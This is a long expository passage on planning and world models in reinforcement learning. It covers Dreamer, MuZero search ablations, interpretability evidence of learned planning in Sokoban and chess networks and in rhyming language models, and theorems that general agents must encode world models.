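Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, plans in the background. Its world model compresses each image into a code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and an action. The agent then imagines sequences of about 15 steps, starting from codes of real situations. A critic network learns from these sequences to estimate the return, and an actor network, which is the agent's policy, learns to choose actions that lead to high estimated returns. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that Dreamer, unlike Dyna, trains its policy only on simulated experience. To act, Dreamer encodes the current image and follows its policy without searching.

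*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, dig for iron and make better tools, so random exploration almost never finds one. DreamerV3 received a reward for each of twelve items along the way and trained for 100 million steps, in a version of the game where blocks break faster than usual.

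Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model. In hour-long games with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of attempts and obtained a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 actions, in 0.7 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning inside the model produced better results than imitation alone.

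### Proofs and robot arms

A planner can have an exact model of mathematics if the proofs are in a formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is a proof step. Lean either rejects the step or returns the new list, as the rules of chess give the next position. One step can split a problem into several parts, and the search has to prove all of them, whereas a chess player chooses only one of the available moves.

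AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, most of them machine-translated from problems written in ordinary language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. During those days, besides searching for proofs, it generated many variations of the problem and continued its reinforcement learning on them, so part of its test-time computation (computation spent on a decision after the main training) was itself trial-and-error learning.

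A robot has no exact model of a kitchen table, but it can plan with a learned one. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the missing parts of a video as abstract codes instead of pixels. They then trained it to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions, using less than 62 hours of recordings. The system receives a photograph of the desired result, samples candidate actions, and predicts the code of the scene after each one. It refines the candidates whose predicted codes are closest to the photograph's code, takes one action, and plans again.

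The model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Given photographs of the intermediate stages, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, managed 15 and 10 per cent. Planning with predictions of compact codes took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video. But the results depended on where the camera stood, and it is unclear how much of the gain over Octo came from planning, because the two systems also differed in their training data and networks.

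By 2026, some researchers were combining prediction and action in one network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes these "world-action models" as learning a policy and a world model jointly. Such a network might act directly, plan at decision time or generate experience for further training, so readers can no longer tell from the term "world model" whether a system plans.

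### Turning off the search in a trained program

The simplest way to measure what search adds is to make a trained program play without it, choosing the move its network rates most probable. When DeepMind's researchers did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Elo rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody can check that figure by playing, but search clearly made the finished player far stronger.

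The network alone was rated only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. The network had become this good by imitating its own searches, so planning also contributed to its 3,055 points. The 2,130 points measure what search adds at decision time, but not how well the same network would play if it had learned without search.

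How much MuZero benefits from searching at decision time depends heavily on the game. In Go, it trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds but kept improving when given up to ten seconds per move, gaining as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. On Atari games, more search helped only a little, and the improvement stopped at around 100 simulations. Even a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy's priors, gave good scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

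"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also reports a test of training without search on one Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man. The test replaced MuZero's targets with those of Q-learning, with the same network size and amount of training. The resulting system learned much more slowly and ended with a far lower score. This supports the idea that search gives a network better targets to learn from. But the change also removed the model's predictions and the separate outputs for priors and value, so search may not account for the whole difference.

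### Turning off the search during training

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these effects by using search for some purposes and not for others. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100, and each figure is the median across tasks.

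| Full search makes the training targets | Search chooses actions in training | Search chooses actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search during training raised the score by 43.6 points, and search during testing added another 9.7. Planning therefore helped mainly by improving what the network learned, both by giving it better targets and by steering the agent into situations it could learn more from. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which a robot swings up a jointed pendulum, where search during testing remained important.

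The agent in the first row is not fully model-free, since it still uses the model to look one step ahead when computing its targets. The table may therefore understate what the model contributes. The experiment also compared scores after a large, fixed amount of training, so it doesn't measure how much experience planning saves.

Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. More search at test time sometimes lowered scores. Most of the agents had trained with 50 simulations per move, and when they were tested with 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of full MuZero. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator gained only about two points. Hamrick and colleagues take these results as a sign that many popular tests don't demand much reasoning, so planning could help more on harder tasks.

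To test whether planning helps agents in new situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and then gave them new mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with an exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still performed far worse than one trained on the new mazes. Both kinds of search relied on priors and values learned from the old mazes, which didn't suit the new ones. The agents needed a value function because they couldn't search all the way to the end of the task.

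### How good is MuZero's model?

He and colleagues tested the learned model more directly, using dozens of agents trained on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They removed the value network from the search so that its success would depend on the model. When they also gave every action the same prior, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It partly worked for the pole, but much less well than the same search with an exact model.

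The model had learned from games the agent had played. It was accurate mainly for actions the agent was already likely to take, and its predictions got worse for less likely sequences. In the pole and landing tasks, a model from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agent found later. A search can't find a much better way to play if the model wrongly predicts the results of playing that way.

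The priors partly protect MuZero from this problem. They speed up the search, as in AlphaZero, and keep it close to familiar actions, where the model's errors are smaller. With the priors restored, the search improved on the policy alone for the pole and the lander, but not in Breakout. He et al. suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the richer representation that a network develops by learning a model. MR.Q's results are consistent with this, as is an experiment in which DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations. But the full MuZero agent, including its value network, still played substantially better with search than without it on all three tasks.

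### Exchanging search for training

If training can absorb the results of search, a designer can choose whether to do more of the computation during training or during play. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, and had them play with different amounts of search. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until there was no search left to remove.

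This trade suits a program that will play millions of games, because it needs to be trained only once. For a single important match, training less and searching longer may take less computation. Jones's figure comes from small Hex boards, where programs could approach perfect play, so the rate may be quite different in other games. His programs also searched during training, so the trade-off he measured, between computation in training and computation during play, does not separate learning from planning.

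In a paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) replaced all search during play with a trained network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in their positions. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates from the current board. To play, it evaluates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without considering any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

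Against other programs, the same network was rated only about 2,300. Its higher rating against people probably overstates its strength, because people may resign in lost positions or miss mistakes that a computer would punish. The network's input is also limited to the current position, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat an earlier one, which matters because a threefold repetition is a draw. Still, a rating of 2,300 is far above that of most chess players, and the network needs no explicit search during a game. Stockfish did the searching beforehand, spending 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single computer about 24 years to run one after another.

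## Can an agent trained only by trial and error learn to plan?

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from Stockfish's searches. A harder case is an agent trained only on reward, with no search and no explicit model. Model-free updates strengthen whatever computation inside the network leads to more reward, and in some tasks that computation could be planning.

### Sokoban without a model

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent on four-box puzzles using an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline.

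The agent's network is called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM's memory is a grid that stores a list of numbers for each square of the board. It updates each square's numbers using those of the surrounding squares. The main version of DRC stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times before every move, with each run called a "tick". Nothing in the design resembles a search tree, and no part of the network is designed to predict the next board.

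After a billion steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of puzzles it hadn't trained on. Networks with planning built into their design did worse. I2A, which simulates sequences of moves with a learned model, solved 84 per cent, and a network modelled on dynamic programming solved 56 per cent. DRC's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on puzzles with seven boxes.

The researchers then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle while its network kept running. On puzzles of medium difficulty, this raised its success rate by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps. Explicit search still did better on the hardest puzzles but took longer. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent of them in 10 hours, while a deeper DRC solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

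Guez and colleagues define planning by its effects. They say an agent that plans should adapt easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time, and DRC did all three. But this behaviour doesn't rule out that the network instead learned a large collection of heuristics, rules that link patterns on the board to good moves without predicting where the moves lead. Extra time would help such a network too if its rules took several ticks to settle on an answer.

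### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

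This definition requires prediction, but the prediction can happen anywhere in the network.

Their agent was a DRC with three layers and three ticks per step, trained for 250 million transitions on puzzles with an 8-by-8 board. It solved 97.3 per cent of unseen puzzles. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. The researchers suspected that these numbers encode whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction, as well as whether it will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each of these two questions has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never.

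To test this, they trained simple classifiers called linear probes. A probe computes a different weighted sum of the 32 numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum. A probe this small can hardly solve the puzzle by itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the memory in a simple form.

The researchers scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They gave the five answers equal weight because "never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always predicted it would otherwise score well. For the agent's own moves, the average F1 was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the layer, while a baseline probe given only what was on the square scored 0.23. For box pushes, the probes scored 0.87 to 0.93 and the baseline scored 0.25.

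That baseline is weak, since it is hard to predict a route from the contents of one square. A stronger baseline, given a patch of the board three squares wide, scored 0.46 for moves and 0.52 for pushes. Probes given the same patch of the agent's memory scored about 0.89 and 0.94, so most of the gap remained.

The team also tested whether the agent stores its next ten actions as an ordered list. Probes for the action three steps ahead, four steps ahead and so on did only a little better than a baseline that read the board, so the plan is apparently more like a map marked with arrows than a list of instructions.

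### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw this map after every tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several often grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends. If each tick added one square to each end of a route, a twelve-square route would take six ticks instead of twelve. AlphaZero and MuZero search only forwards, but Sokoban suits bidirectional search because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

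The maps also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating its plans. In some puzzles, the first route ran through a corridor where the agent could never get behind the box to push it, and within a few ticks a longer route replaced the first. In others, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and one switched to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-puzzle, the route changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some puzzles but not in others.

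The researchers selected and interpreted these drawings themselves, but they also ran a test that can be scored. In each puzzle, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. If the plan grows backwards from the far end, the agent should need more time to avoid this mistake in longer corridors. To solve at least half the puzzles, it needed no extra steps with corridors of length 2, two at length 10 and three at length 14. A rule such as "don't block corridors" wouldn't obviously take longer to apply to a long corridor, so this result is better evidence of search than the overall gain from extra time.

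In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that another network of the same design often walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it extra time to improve its plan. Training encouraged this pacing, even though every step in Sokoban carries a small penalty. The plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead.

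### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affects behaviour by changing the plan. The probe's weights for "left" are a list of 32 numbers, and adding this list to the network's memory for a square pushes the network towards representing "left" there.

They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. They then wrote "never" along the short option and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle the long way. As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

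| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, random lists | Box takes the long route | Same, random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between lists. Presumably almost any large disturbance along the short path can drive the agent off it. When the researchers left out the "never" labels and added only the arrows, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. The results for boxes in the third layer are more convincing than the higher figures for walking, because random disturbance explains little of them.

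Researchers could also help the agent by rewriting its plan. It failed all of another 200 corridor puzzles unless it had extra steps before moving. When the researchers added an arrow at the corridor's entrance, as if the plan had already grown back that far, the agent solved puzzles it had otherwise failed.

### A model of the moves in the weights

The evidence so far shows that the network forms a plan, improves it and acts on it, but not how it works out where a push would lead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced this in the weights of a trained DRC and found that the plan could be read without probes. Of the 96 numbers the network stores for each square, 59 carry information about future movement. One, for example, is high wherever a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 "path channels" had stored from the previous step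 reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The network extends its plan using kernels, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. In a channel for moving right, one kernel copies activity from each square to the square on its right, where a push would take the box. Another copies activity the opposite way, to trace a route back from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so routes turn mainly when they can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values that stop a route from growing. The same kernels then carry these negative values back along the blocked route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can form. When two routes conflict, the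 one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

This is the most direct answer to the heuristics objection. A heuristic maps a pattern to a move, whereas these kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, and the network applies them repeatedly to build a route it may never have taken before. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. Guided by this account, they multiplied the kernels' strength by 1.4, which stabilises longer paths, and the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

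The result is still a narrow one. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and a move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so the design makes this kind of planning easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a more ordinary network with 24 blocks and no recurrence, where the plan improved from block to block instead of from tick to tick. They call this evidence preliminary, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. (Whether any sufficiently general agent must contain a model is a question for theory.)

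Their tests also made only one of the two changes used to distinguish planning from habit in animals. They added a wall, which changes what an action leads to, but never changed what an outcome was worth. In Sokoban, filling a target always earns the same reward, so training didn't require the network to learn a target's value separately from the target itself. It might keep planning routes to a target that had become worthless, just as overtrained rats keep pressing the lever.

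### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a less convenient test, because a move can affect squares on the far side of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The paper examined only the program's policy network, which proposes a move without any search.

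The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from another position, and measured how much this changed the network's choice of move. Squares that matter later in the best line had an unusually large effect. If the best line puts a rook on h4 two turns from now, the activity on h4 influences the first move. Some parts of the network carry information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

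*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. The network also considers alternative lines.

To favour look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues used tactical puzzles with one clearly best line, in which simple heuristics were likely to fail. Their results refute the claim that the network has only heuristics, but they don't show how often look-ahead decides its moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their tests on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead", so a network can have a working look-ahead mechanism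 and still play the move favoured by its learned priors.

Leela, like other programs in the AlphaZero family, learns by imitating the results of its own searches, so its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of a search algorithm that people wrote. Only the Sokoban networks show planning that developed from reward alone.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line

For years it was unclear whether language models choose any words in advance. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes their main example, in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit"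 features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

The intervention shows that the early activity helped determine the rhyme. The result meets two of Bush and colleagues' conditions, since the model represented a future word and that word influenced the line. It is much less clear whether the model evaluated "rabbit" and "habit" by predicting how each would affect the line. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the original study also found features for the planned word in only about half of its poems.

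Later studies of open models differ on how common this is, partly because their tests measure different things. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme in advance, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between to lead up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But the words in between seemed to do little to prepare for the new rhyme, because the models were just as likely to produce it after the words of the original line as after words written for the new rhyme.

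*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the coming rhyme was concentrated around the line break, more clearly in larger models. Probes are weaker evidence here than in Sokoban, because the last word of the first line already fixes the sound that the second line needs. *Planning or Improvisation?* instead tested whether interventions changed the output, using small models and 8,640 generated lines. Interventions at the line break almost completely controlled the next token but had no effect six words later, and the models selected the rhyme only when they reached it. Planning may require a model with more than 2.6 billion parameters, the largest size tested, or the plan may take a form that the method couldn't detect.

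Even the clearest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes, doesn't show that trial and error produced the planning. The model learned to write by predicting human text, and human poets often pick a rhyme before they write the line. Picking the rhyme first would also help a network predict what those poets wrote.

### Written reasoning

A reasoning model can also plan in words. It writes down an approach and tries it, and the result becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next token. The written steps give it extra time to compute, as the idle steps did for the Sokoban agent.

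Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained primarily by reinforcement learning. R1's written reasoning includes "aha moments", in which it revises its approach after a mistake, much as the Sokoban agent drops an unworkable route from its map. The parallel is suggestive, but the map is part of the mechanism that produces the agent's moves, while R1's written reasoning is evidence about behaviour and may not be what produces its answers. The equivalent of the Sokoban experiments would be to rewrite a step of R1's reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

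The Sokoban network began with random weights, so it must have learned to plan from reward. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, began as a language model trained on human text, which contains many examples of people checking their work and starting again. Reinforcement learning may have made that behaviour more frequent without creating it, and researchers still dispute how much new reasoning ability such training adds.

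## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The Sokoban agent developed a model of its moves although nobody had built one in. Other capable machines may not need one. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) wrote that "the world is its own best model" and argued that a robot seldom needs an internal model because it can look at its surroundings instead.

Brooks was reacting against robots such as Shakey, which researchers at SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a map, planned a path through the map and then moved. Such robots were extremely slow, and most of their computation went into perceiving and mapping. They also relied on their surroundings staying still. One of them, the Cart, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun. Brooks's robots kept reading their sensors and reacted to whatever was there.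 The first, Allen, outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation.

Brooks objected specifically to *complete* models of the environment, which he wrote are impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary" for competent action. He let his robots store some information from one moment to the next. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the idea, quotes him on critics who took an earlier paper of his to advocate "absolutely no representation". He believed his approach could extend to all of human intelligence, but he called that an empirical question.

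Looking works well for obstacles in view, but it helps less when the commuter from the first section has to decide at home whether to avoid a bridge across town.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

More than thirty years later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) answered Brooks by proving that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

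The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The goal of cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger has a depth of 3.

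The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time.

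Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that computes an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table gives the largest possible error for a transition that happens half the time.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | No useful limit |
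| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy still needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For example, the chance of more than 600 heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin is about one in ten billion, so an agent that bets on it would fall far short of even a tenth of the best success rate.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. At a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error limit for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015, so the recovered model could omit that transition. An agent may therefore meet the definition without representing a danger that has a 1% chance of occurring.

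### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.7. In a simplified version of the proof, the robot can satisfy its goal in two ways:

- Press the left button first, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes.
- Press the right button first, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

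The robot has to return to the same state before each push, which it can always do because every state is reachable. Its only real decision is which button to press. At k = 6, the chance of more than six openings is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the right button. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 0.62, so it presses the left one. The switch from right to left means that the median number of openings is seven, so P is near 0.7. An observer can work this out from which button the robot would press first for each k, without watching it push the door.

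An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the wrong button at k = 6 or k = 7 would succeed less than 90 per cent as often as the right one. At δ = 0.5 the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise. More pushes make the estimate more precise but also make the goal deeper. Each push takes two sub-goals, one to return and push and one for the result, so a goal with ten pushes and the button has a depth of 21.

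These goals are in effect bets on the transition probabilities, so an agent naturally has to know the probabilities to choose well. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, about one for each value of k. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work, but they haven't shown that everyday tasks would. For example, a robot could be good at a hundred household jobs but bad at estimating how often a door will open in fifty pushes.

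The goals also rule out Brooks's strategy. The robot must choose a button before it has touched the door, and it can't undo a wrong choice. If it could first push the door a few hundred times and count the results, it could choose well without starting with a model of the door, though it would then have the probabilities it had just learned in memory. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will need to learn some things on the spot wherever it can't learn an accurate model in advance. The theorem therefore applies most directly where looking first is impossible or too dangerous.

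### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no limit at n = 1, and the reason follows from a second theorem. If an agent is perfect at goals that concern only the next state but may fail at longer ones, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose a green button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and a red one with probability 0.8. The best choice is green, and it would still be green if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. To act well, the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions in a state have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

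An agent like this could still contain a model. If it stored each action's chance of success for every possible next state, its value table would be a complete list of transition probabilities. But it wouldn't need those probabilities, because a ranking of the actions would be enough. An agent trained on a single reward can work with even less information. In the two-path example, Q-learning stored the reward for each path but not where the path led. Richens and colleagues' result applies to agents that handle many different goals, so it doesn't imply that a program trained to play one video game must contain a model of the game.

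### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Real agents tend to do well at some goals and fail at others. The theorem gives no guarantee for them, since δ has to cover the worst case. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version of their procedure on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

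Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, but the procedure still recovered good models. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in a transition probability was 0.066 when the questions used goals of depth 10, and 0.032 at depth 100. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced it to 0.031. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

These agents were model-based, meaning that each one fitted a model to its random steps and planned with it, although the procedure used only the resulting choices. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 pairs of state and action, each pair has 100 records on average. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 records is typically off by about 0.03, so the procedure was probably recovering the agent's model almost perfectly. The experiment is therefore a good test of the extraction method, but it can't show that a model-free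 agent would develop a model.

### Chance and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was, which may be its least conspicuous assumption. Sokoban breaks this assumption because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Sokoban agent, which gave the clearest evidence of a learned model. It also doesn't cover environments that change over time, such as one with a door that sticks more every winter.

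*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two other assumptions from the original proof. One was that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extended the proof to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This restriction is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its button succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices carry no information about the door. The error limit is also looser. For δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and a depth of 101, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

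The second extension covers agents that see only part of the state. It even holds when all states look identical to the agent, which Cifuentes himself finds counterintuitive. He gives three reasons for caution:

- The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.
- After the first action, moving at random is a perfect strategy, because the goals have no deadline. With a penalty for taking too long, the result might be false.
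- If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

The extension therefore says little about what a robot with a narrow field of view has to know to do its job.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original proof, a goal with ten pushes has to list every possible order of successes and failures, 1,024 in all. His goals have only two alternatives each, such as "press left, and the door opens three times in a row" or "press right, and it stays shut five times in a row". With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original formula. The new goals are still bets, but they are much closer to instructions someone might give.

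### Containing a model and using it

Suppose someone computes the best action for every history and goal and writes the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table meets Richens and colleagues' definition, and the procedure would recover the door's probability from the agent's choices. But the agent itself never predicts anything, because whoever filled in the table already made the predictions.

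Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a capable agent's policy encodes a model, meaning that someone could work out the model from the policy. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Zhu's list of uses of the term "world model" includes the view that even a policy implicitly contains one. In that sense, a purely model-free algorithm can produce an agent with a world model, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the success of model-free training.

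Memory limits weaken the objection but don't remove it. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real table could have an entry for each one. The test environment has only 2,000 transition probabilities. A network that handles a vast range of goals has to compress its answers, and an obvious way to do that is to store the probabilities and compute with them. But the extraction procedure needs only a few goals for each transition, and an agent might have memorised the answers to those.

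The procedure can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent that predicts accurately but plans poorly may choose badly, and its choices would then reveal little about its model. Probes of its internal activity might still find the model.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to change the suspected model and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans. Richens and colleagues worry that this is circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. The worry seems overstated for an experiment that could have given the opposite result. If the Sokoban agent had ignored its rewritten plan, that would have been evidence against Bush and colleagues' account.

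For some purposes, it is enough for the policy to encode a model. Several proposals for making AI safe depend on an accurate model of the environment that people could use to check an agent's plans before it acts. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting that model from the agent, whose knowledge may exceed that of its supervisors. Their procedure queries transitions one by one, so it would have to be far more efficient to work outside a small test environment.

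They also conclude that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since learning a model is unavoidable. That conclusion goes further than the proof, which establishes what a finished agent must contain but not how much experience or computation model-based or model-free training needs to produce one.

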